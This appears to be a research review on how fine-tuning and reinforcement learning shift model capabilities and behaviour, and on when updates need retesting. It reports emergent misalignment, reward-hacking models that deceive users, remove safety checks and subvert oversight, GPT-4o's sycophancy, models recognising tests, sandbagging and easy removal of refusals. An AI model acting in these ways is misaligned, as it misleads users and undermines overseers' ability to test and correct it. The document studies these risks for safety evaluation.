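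Researchers usually measure the size of a weight change as ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, where W is the model's weights, ΔW is the change in them and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports that a stretch of pre-training moves the weights by about a third of their norm, a stage of supervised fine-tuning by about a tenth, and a released stage of direct preference optimization by only a thousandth to a ten-thousandth. Direct preference optimization trains a model to favour one of two answers, and developers commonly use it to teach refusals. So a stage that affects whether a model refuses can move the weights a hundred to a thousand times less than supervised fine-tuning does.

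A model's outputs are much more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. For a small change Δ, the shift in the model's probabilities for the next word is roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ, where the matrix F gives the sensitivity in each direction. Suppose a toy model has 1,000 weights, one with a sensitivity of 100 and the rest with a sensitivity of 0.01 each. The average sensitivity is about 0.11, so changing only the sensitive weight shifts the outputs about 900 times as much as a typical random change of the same length. *What a Weight Update Buys* calls this ratio leverage and computes it for real training stages.

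Leverage is closer to what a tester wants to know, but it measures how far the outputs move, not whether they become more dangerous. An update that changes only the answers about explosives would barely change an average over ordinary text. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), an audit of a model specialised for medicine, likewise treats measures of size as descriptive. These measures show where an update is large, but not what causes the behaviour.

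A model's behaviour can also return to normal while a change to its weights remains. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights directly to change its behaviour, then fine-tuned the model. The behaviour reverted substantially, but the edit stayed in place. About 93% of the fine-tuning update along the edited direction pointed away from the axis that would have undone the edit.

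### How narrow training spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes and did not mention them. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as how to make money quickly, and had another model grade the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, interpret the gap between the two rates as a sign of selection effects.

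Training on secure code did not produce the effect. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared. They called the effect emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals because the model gives harmful answers to harmless questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, but saw no strong signal on a standard benchmark of harmful requests.

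Training on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI wrote wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the eight sets made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on the matching correct answers did not. The effect also appeared in a helpful-only version of the model, so lost safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

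A leading explanation has four steps:

1. In pre-training, the model learns to continue texts by many kinds of author, including villains and people who give sarcastic advice.
2. Each layer of the network passes on a long list of numbers, its activations. A trait such as malice corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists.
3. Fine-tuning on bad code favours any change that makes bad code more probable, and strengthening the malicious direction does this.
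4. The network uses the same direction in conversations about money or boredom, so its answers there change too.

A rank-one update adds the product of a single column b and a single row a to a layer's weight matrix W, so for an input x the layer produces Wx + (a·x)b. The update always adds the same vector b, scaled by a·x. If a·x is large for most inputs, training on one subject pushes the answers on most subjects the same way. Turner and colleagues, as summarised by Wang and colleagues, produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one update to one matrix. They also found that models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training moved the activations for its own prompts and for unrelated test prompts in similar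 directions.

To look for the traits themselves, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features. Of its 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Amplifying single features in these models produced up to 62% misaligned answers.

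Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the structure exists before the harmful fine-tuning. He extracted a small set of directions from an untouched 14-billion-parameter model by comparing its activations on prompts describing a reckless speaker and a careful one. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Random directions had no such effect. This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, but it comes from one model, and blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cautions that two fine-tuned models can share components that do different jobs in each.

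### Sudden jumps and quick repairs

Turner and colleagues reported a sharp switch from aligned to misaligned behaviour during training. Schreiber and Goldstein saw something similar in DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters. They compared a copy trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. The two scored about equally well on alignment for the first eight of 40 training steps. Then the insecure-code copy's alignment deteriorated sharply, after it had already learned 93% of the coding task. Two checkpoints a few steps apart can therefore get different results on the same test.

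A model's score can jump even when the model changes smoothly inside. When a model chooses between two words, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the gap between their internal scores. If g rises steadily from −2 to 2, the probability climbs from 12% to 88%, and most of the visible change happens in a short stretch of training. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) traced sudden jumps in small models to a gap of this kind smoothly crossing zero. Rao and colleagues looked for the internal transition in their Qwen model and found an abrupt turn in the weights in the first phase of training but not in later ones. The turn did not consistently coincide with misaligned answers. Either way, test results from a checkpoint before the jump do not apply to one after it.

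Repair can be just as fast. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after the insecure-code training and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, about 120 examples. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, unrelated to code, brought them down to 0.5%. Rao and colleagues at first saw a recovery after 40 examples, but their safe answers were much longer than their risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

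Retraining a misaligned model may also hide the problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard test questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. Mixing good data with the insecure code had the same result. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt told it to format them as Python text. A developer who retrains a model to fix misalignment and reruns only the standard test could miss this.

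### Refusals that depend on little

Emergent misalignment, at least in its strong form, needs bad training data, but a model's refusals can weaken without any. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data can make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews the explanations that followed. Qi's group later found that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer, and Wei and colleagues found that safety depends on a sparse set of parameters.

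Both findings imply that refusals are easy to lose. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on those before it. If safety training has mostly changed the opening of an answer, the rest follows from how it begins. Suppose a model opens with a refusal to 98% of harmful requests and complies with the rest. If fine-tuning lowers that figure to 80%, harmful answers rise tenfold, from 2% to 20%, even though fine-tuning has changed only how the model chooses its first few words.

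Fine-tuning a model on school mathematics adjusts its weights to make the example solutions more probable. The examples contain no harmful requests or refusals, so the training objective does not penalise the model for refusing less. If the update happens to change the few weights that refusals depend on, training does not correct it. Researchers have also found that refusal can depend on a single direction in the activations. Anyone who holds the model's weights can use this to remove its refusals on purpose.

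Newer experiments confirm the basic result. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models with public weights, though by less than training on harmful data did. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. The largest figure comes from *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), where the success rate of harmful requests rose from single digits to as much as 87%. That is a worst case, because the researchers chose harmless recordings for their closeness to harmful ones.

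In the audio models, fine-tuning suppressed refusals but left the models able to detect harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning of text models disrupts the mechanism near the output that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. That would also explain why safety is often easy to restore.

### Weights that the whole network depends on

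A few unusually large weights, which researchers call super weights, matter to everything a model does. They are in the layers that process each word. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) trained only the 100 largest in OLMo-1B, a model with roughly a billion parameters, and froze the rest. Accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 60.65% to 25.30%, about what guessing would give. OLMo-7B's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.3%. Training 8,192 such weights instead of 100 did not help.

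The experiment shows that changing one in every ten million of a model's weights can ruin it, though it changed 100 weights at once and confined all the training to them. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes more widely, and the LoRA variants in the same paper do not change the matrices that contain the super weights. This kind of damage is the easiest to catch, since a model reduced to guessing fails almost any test. The result is no reason to expect that a small update will make a model more dangerous without anyone noticing.

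### How often small updates change behaviour

Most published demonstrations come from researchers looking for an effect, and the attempts to measure how common it is have given mixed results.

| Source | Models and training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 open models, insecure code | Misaligned in both training runs for 2 models, in one of two runs for 3 more |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 open models, reckless medical advice | Misaligned in all 12 |
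| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, ordinary and flawed data written by people | Under 1% misaligned answers, leaving out models that had become incoherent |
| Nadaf | One 14-billion-parameter model, insecure code | 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, against 4.5–8.0% for the "security course" version |

Nadaf's row is a failed replication of the original control, since the supposedly harmless version did slightly worse. Dubiński and colleagues found a related problem in GPT-4.1. Training on the security-course data did make it misaligned when the test prompts contained cues from that training. Harmless data can sometimes cause misalignment too. In *Position* (2026), which asks for stronger evidence in this field, models gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5% of the time after training on scatological ones.

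Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on each of 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment, and tested eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons of mass destruction, on topics outside the training data. If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is (r′ − r)/(1 − r), the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. For example, a rise from 0.60 to 0.76 gives 0.16/0.40 = 0.4.

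The models' average scores across all behaviours and data sets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers stayed near zero. Qwen3.8-27B's low score may reflect its unusual architecture, because the LoRA training reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each combination also had only one training run. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, but Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size among models of 4 to 70 billion parameters.

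These results support the view that a small update with good data rarely makes a model malicious. They provide less evidence about refusals, which harmless fine-tuning does weaken. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) reports that refusal rates barely moved in three of four fine-tuned models, but those three refused only about 2–3% of harmful requests throughout, so they had almost no refusals to lose. The researchers also chose their data sets to test hypotheses, not to sample the updates that companies release, so the figures can't give a rate for real releases.

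A clean score on one test is weak evidence as well. Averaged over the eight models, the copies trained on insecure code scored zero on Betley's eight questions, but their discrimination measure rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but more often deceived users about tools and removed safety checks.

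### Why tendencies shift more easily than abilities

In the comparison by Domingues and colleagues, general ability changed by no more than 1.7 percentage points in six of the eight models and fell by about six points in the other two. No model gained more than 1.3 points. The tests covered school-level science, arithmetic and following instructions. Behaviour changed much more than ability in most of these models.

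One reason is that shifting a model's propensities takes less information than teaching it a new ability. A weak signal can shift a propensity because the model only has to choose differently among things it can already do. Wang and colleagues made OpenAI's o3-mini misaligned through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The reward was a single number, which carries far less information than thousands of written answers, and they suggest that it drew on something the model already contained. A new ability, such as planning the steps of a difficult laboratory procedure, requires many facts and skills that fit together, and a few thousand short examples can supply only some of them.

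A small update can, however, reveal an ability that the tests missed. Suppose a model could reach 0.75 on a virology test but scores 0.40 because it refuses many of the questions. If fine-tuning on customer-service conversations weakens its refusals, its score may rise to 0.70 without it learning any virology. The measured score M has risen, but C\*, the best score a determined user could reach, was already high. Testing a good helpful-only version before the update would have shown this. An update can have the same effect by removing a bad habit that holds a model back, such as the one that left an early snapshot of Claude Opus 5 stuck checking its own protein designs.

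How much a small update affects the claim that a model cannot do something depends heavily on how thoroughly the developer originally elicited its capabilities. Thorough elicitation does not protect the claim that the model will not do something, because the update can change the tendency that the developer measured.

The evidence that small updates reveal existing abilities rather than create new ones is still thin. The data sets in the comparison by Domingues and colleagues contained bad advice and other misbehaviour, and were not meant to teach the models a dangerous skill. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found that reinforcement with rewards changes behaviour while largely preserving a model's inherited internal structure, whereas supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite it. However, that study tested repetition and flattery, which are tendencies, not abilities. None of this evidence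 applies to the large reinforcement learning runs that developers use to build new skills.

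## How much can further training raise capabilities or shift behaviour?

Developers can use reinforcement learning to raise a model's scores on hard reasoning tests several times over, with a small fraction of the computation used to train the base model. The fine-tuning experiments on a few thousand examples mostly changed tendencies rather than abilities, so they are a poor guide to the effects of training runs designed to build skills. The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for one such run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

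### Training on answers that a program can check

The run produced a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, which it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained the model directly on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, reasoning at length before each final answer.
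2. A program gave each answer a reward, r. It compared mathematical results with known solutions, ran code against test cases and checked that the answer had the required format.
3. For each question, the program turned the 16 rewards into advantages, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The training algorithm made answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, with a limit on how much one step could change.

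If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs problems that the model already solves occasionally. DeepSeek explains its success by saying that pre-training on large amounts of mathematics and code had left the base model able to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen.

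The algorithm also penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. But DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the penalty discouraged large changes between replacements without limiting the total change over the whole run.

### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained

The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from repeated attempts.

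The gains depended heavily on question difficulty. On a separate set of mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, the model quickly reached 90–95% on levels 1 to 3 and stayed there. Accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4, and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. A tester who used only the easier problems would have seen almost no change for most of the run, while the model kept improving on the hardest ones.

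Progress was also uneven. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The model's style of reasoning changed around the same time. Early in training, it hardly used the word "wait" to interrupt and correct itself. It did so occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and sharply more often after step 8,000.

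DeepSeek ran 512 chips for about 198 hours and put the rental cost at $202,000. Its settings capped the length of each answer, so the model wrote at most about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of what it read in pre-training. Each of these tokens takes more computation than a pre-training token, because the model has to write it before learning from it. The share of computation is therefore larger than the share of text, but probably still small.

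The low cost of this training is relevant to the gap between M, the best score that testers measured, and C\*, the best that a determined user could reach. Because DeepSeek-V3 is an open model, anyone who knew the method and could pay for the chips could have done the same training. The 15.6% measured on the base model was therefore far below what its weights could support.

### Which checkpoint the tester gets

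R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built the model it released, DeepSeek-R1, in further stages, with three intermediate versions. It trained Dev1 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, Dev2 with reinforcement learning, and Dev3 with supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. It then trained Dev3 for a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning to produce R1.

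| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating, competitive programming | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

A tester who received Dev1 would have underestimated the released model's AIME mathematics score by 21 points. Dev3 nearly matched the released model in mathematics, but its Codeforces programming rating was 283 points lower, the difference between beating 92% and 96% of human competitors. DeepSeek describes the final round's gains in mathematics and code as marginal, which fits the AIME score better than the Codeforces rating. On the science questions, the final model did worse than R1-Zero. Later checkpoints are not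 always more capable in every field, so testers have good reason to take the highest score across several snapshots, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point improvement on one test is hard to compare with a ten-point improvement on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for gains made after pre-training, called the compute-equivalent gain. It is the ratio C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the estimated computation needed to reach, by pre-training alone, the score the model achieves after an enhancement such as fine-tuning. If fine-tuning lifts a model to a score that would otherwise have taken five times the training computation, the gain is 5.

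The researchers ran no experiments but worked from published results, and often they could only give a lower bound on the gain. For example, they estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computation to train as Toolformer, a much smaller model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, so its gain on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation.

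| Enhancement involving training | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% |
| WebGPT: fine-tuning to answer questions with a browser | Over 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific data | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% |
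| InstructGPT: training on human instructions and preferences | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.31% |

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain above 5, meaning that each improved performance on a test as much as more than five times the training would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They had little confidence in any single figure but more in the general picture. They also warned that a gain of 5 on one test does not make a model as useful overall as five times the training would, because extra pre-training helps almost everywhere, while an enhancement often helps in only one field.

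DeepSeek's results, a little over a year later, fit the general picture, but R1-Zero's gain on AIME was too large to express in this unit using models of the day. That would require an ordinary model, trained with more computation, that scored 77.9%, and DeepSeek's comparison includes none. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1-Zero but conventional post-training, scored 39.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16.0% and GPT-4o 9.3%.

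The same training raised scores on other tests far less. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and R1 scored 90.8%. On a set of real software repairs, the score rose from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take too long to run. A safety team mainly wants to know whether the gain is in a dangerous field, and a single figure for a round of post-training doesn't show that.

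### How far successive releases move

Developers now apply such training repeatedly and release the results as numbered updates. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and gave this as a reason for automated tests that can keep pace.

OpenAI's coding models show how such updates can take a model across a capability threshold. In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity but expected models to cross it "in the near future". It described the cybersecurity capabilities of GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for coding, as significantly stronger but still below High. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first release that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said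 it was the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company lacks definitive evidence of this and is treating the model as High as a precaution, because it cannot rule the capability out.

OpenAI bases that judgement on three tests, and a model has to pass all three before the company will consider it High. The tests gave very different pictures of the distance between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex:

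- In professional hacking competitions, where the model must break into a prepared system to find a hidden text, the two scored the same.
- On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, the newer model scored 90% and the older one 87%.
- On the Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish, the newer model passed 12 of 15 scenarios and the older one 8.

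According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked consistency, which the company measures with CVE-Bench. The three-point difference between the two models on CVE-Bench is weak evidence of a change. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts. If it tested both models this way and the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points. The Cyber Range result looks much more like a real advance, but it is also noisy. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials, so a model with a 4% chance of success per trial passes about half the time. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, but failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed.

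Refusal rates also changed between versions. On a test of practical knowledge about biological threats, GPT-5.2-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 0.1% of the time, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 30% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model. GPT-5.2 Thinking's score seemed to dip only because of these refusals and limited answers. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that a more cautious version does not look less capable.

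### What GPT-5.4 inherited

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model, in March 2026. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5.2 Thinking, and in cyberattack, as it had GPT-5.3-Codex. It built the cyber safeguards on those for GPT-5.3-Codex, but reran the three cyber tests instead of reusing earlier results. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios and scored below GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench.

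OpenAI kept GPT-5.4's High label even though its scores dropped on two tests. This was the safer choice, because if the label is wrong, the company only applies some unnecessary safeguards. Carrying over a "below High" label would be much riskier, since a mistake would leave a dangerous model without protection. A High label can also be too low for later versions. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the next threshold, Critical, only seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex.

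OpenAI measured AI self-improvement on final checkpoints and concluded that GPT-5.4 had no plausible chance of reaching OpenAI's High capability level in that area. Two outside testers, the security company Irregular and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, each received a near-final checkpoint that OpenAI called representative. Apollo found that in 21.3% of cases the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, a higher rate than for earlier models. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, two versions can behave differently in testing because one recognises tests more often.

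### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Further training can also change how a model treats its users without making it more capable in any dangerous field. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honest or useful answers. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that this behaviour clearly went against the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

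In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines many reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check.

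A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of 0.1, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.94 to 0.81. Raising the weight to 0.2 still leaves it ahead, by 0.88 to 0.82. A second increase, to 0.3, puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.83 to 0.82. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, though neither increase would have done so by itself.

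The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour, and users in a small trial liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company had discussed the risk. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their explicit concerns were about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test and trial results and released the model.

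OpenAI changed its mind after two days of monitoring. Late on Sunday, 27 April, it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had compared the system prompts before and after the rollback and identified differences that could have caused the flattery. His comparison cannot show whether those differences caused the problem or were part of the fix, because OpenAI had just edited the prompt in response, and the company's own account attributes the flattery to training.

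OpenAI had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be minor. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when it can't measure them well. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to introduce an optional early trial for some releases, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

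### When cheating in training spreads

User ratings are a poor measure of how good an answer is, and tests written by programmers can be too. A model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek saw a version of this while training R1. When it rewarded R1 using scores from another model trained to judge helpfulness, the reward kept rising while R1's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore limited this kind of reward to the last 400 of the final 1,700 training steps.

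That kind of hacking mainly makes a model worse at its job. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying result in November 2025, summarised in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). Models that learned to hack rewards in reinforcement learning could become broadly misaligned. They reasoned about undesirable goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to subvert oversight. This resembles the emergent misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code, but these models were not given bad examples and found the cheats themselves while training on the kind of tasks developers use to improve coding.

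*Shallow Beliefs* reproduced the spread from reward hacking to broader misalignment and compared two remedies. One of them, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt during training that presents reward hacking as acceptable. The model still learned to hack but did not become broadly misaligned. As in the "security course" version of the insecure-code experiment, this may be because cheating that the instructions permit does not fit the pattern of a malicious character.

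The second remedy was to teach the model the same idea beforehand, by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers then ran the same reinforcement learning. The model endorsed the idea when asked about it but still became broadly misaligned. This failure matters for testers because asking a retrained model about its values is an easy way to check it, and here the answers would have been falsely reassuring.

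A developer who uses inoculation still releases a model that has learned to cheat on tasks, and will need to fix the rewards or train the habit away.

### Would a compute figure have flagged these cases?

Early company policies used a four- or sixfold increase in effective compute as a trigger for new tests. R1-Zero's training added far less raw computation than that, but effective compute also counts better methods, and a fair estimate based on AIME would surely have passed the trigger. To make that estimate, however, DeepSeek would have had to measure the model's new scores, which means running the test that the trigger is supposed to prompt. It would also have had to choose a benchmark, and MMLU would have given a much lower figure than AIME. A developer could instead base the trigger on the amount of reinforcement learning alone, for instance by testing after every thousand steps. That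 would have caught R1-Zero's gains with little effort, though models that learn faster would need shorter intervals.

OpenAI did not visibly use a compute figure in its decision on GPT-5.3-Codex. The company ran the same three tests on each successive release, and the results crossed its thresholds. Outsiders would also struggle to apply a compute-based trigger for new tests to this series, because the training section of the GPT-5.4 card describes the data and method but not the amount of computation.

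A rule based on elapsed time might have required new tests for the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in just under a year, so a three-month rule would have required tests after some updates but not others. Even if it had applied to this one, the tests would have covered biology and cyberattack, and the model would have passed them.

The amount of computation used in training is even less informative about the effects of reward hacking. Whether a system prompt permits the cheating can determine whether training produces a broadly misaligned model, even when the tasks, rewards and number of steps are the same.

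A record of changes to the rewards would have been a better warning in both cases of shifted behaviour. OpenAI knew that it had added a signal from user ratings, and a developer can check whether its coding tasks have tests that a model can cheat. But OpenAI says it is always experimenting with new signals, so requiring behavioural tests after every reward change would mean running them at nearly every update. That is workable only if the tests take little enough effort to run each time.

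## Can changes made for safety be exempted from retesting?

A developer that trains a model only to refuse more requests can usually keep its old capability results, but it needs new evidence about how the model behaves. Such changes are like security patches. A developer finds that its model helps with something it should refuse, or that it flatters or deceives users, and then trains the model to stop or adds a filter. Requiring a full assessment after every fix would delay the fixes, which is a serious argument for exempting them.

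### The case for an exemption

A full assessment mostly measures dangerous capability, and developers often measure this on a helpful-only version, which rarely refuses. Suppose this version scores 0.60 on a virology test where the danger threshold is 0.80. If the developer then trains the public version to refuse virology questions, users get less virology help from it than before. The 0.60 score is still an upper limit, so repeating the test would add nothing.

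According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o by removing refusals from the post-training data and then training the model to answer every query. Later refusal training on the public version does not change the weights of this separate version, so retesting it would repeat the same questions on the same weights.

Delaying a safety fix for retesting can also harm users. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for testing most risks. If a model has started to encourage users to harm themselves, spending that long testing its biology skills before releasing the fix would leave users at risk. A developer that has to pay for a full assessment each time it corrects a fault also has a reason to save corrections for the next major release, or to look less hard for faults.

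An exemption for safety changes would cover few updates. The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, studied 143 changelogs that five AI companies published between October 2023 and January 2025. Its article *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* reports that 4.8% of the updates focused on safety and security, while 61.1% could increase systemic risk. The article recommends comprehensive assessment for updates that expand capabilities, simplified assessment or none for minor ones, and encouragement for safety updates. It does not propose a blanket exemption, and it warns that significant gains in capability could be missed if changes are not defined and measured correctly.

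Some company rules have already had the effect of exempting some safety changes from retesting. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for retesting after a notable gain in capability or six months of accumulated fine-tuning, and a single refusal patch would have met neither condition.

### When the capability result still holds

The ceiling argument is sound if the testers drew out the helpful-only version's full ability, that version had the same skill-building training as the public one, and the update contains only safety training. In practice, the last condition is the hardest to meet. Developers tend to apply fixes to their newest checkpoint, which may have learned other things since the tests, and to ship several improvements together, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

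Safety training can also raise a measured score by making a model try harder. Some models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. If a model did this during capability tests, training it later to be honest will raise its score without adding any ability. Anthropic reviewed samples of Claude Opus 4's reasoning during capability tests and saw no signs of strategic sandbagging. But when asked for detailed instructions for making influenza virus, the helpful-only version planned to give less detail for safety reasons in around 2% of its reasoning transcripts. That is too rare to shift most scores much, but it shows that training for helpfulness did not remove every refusal.

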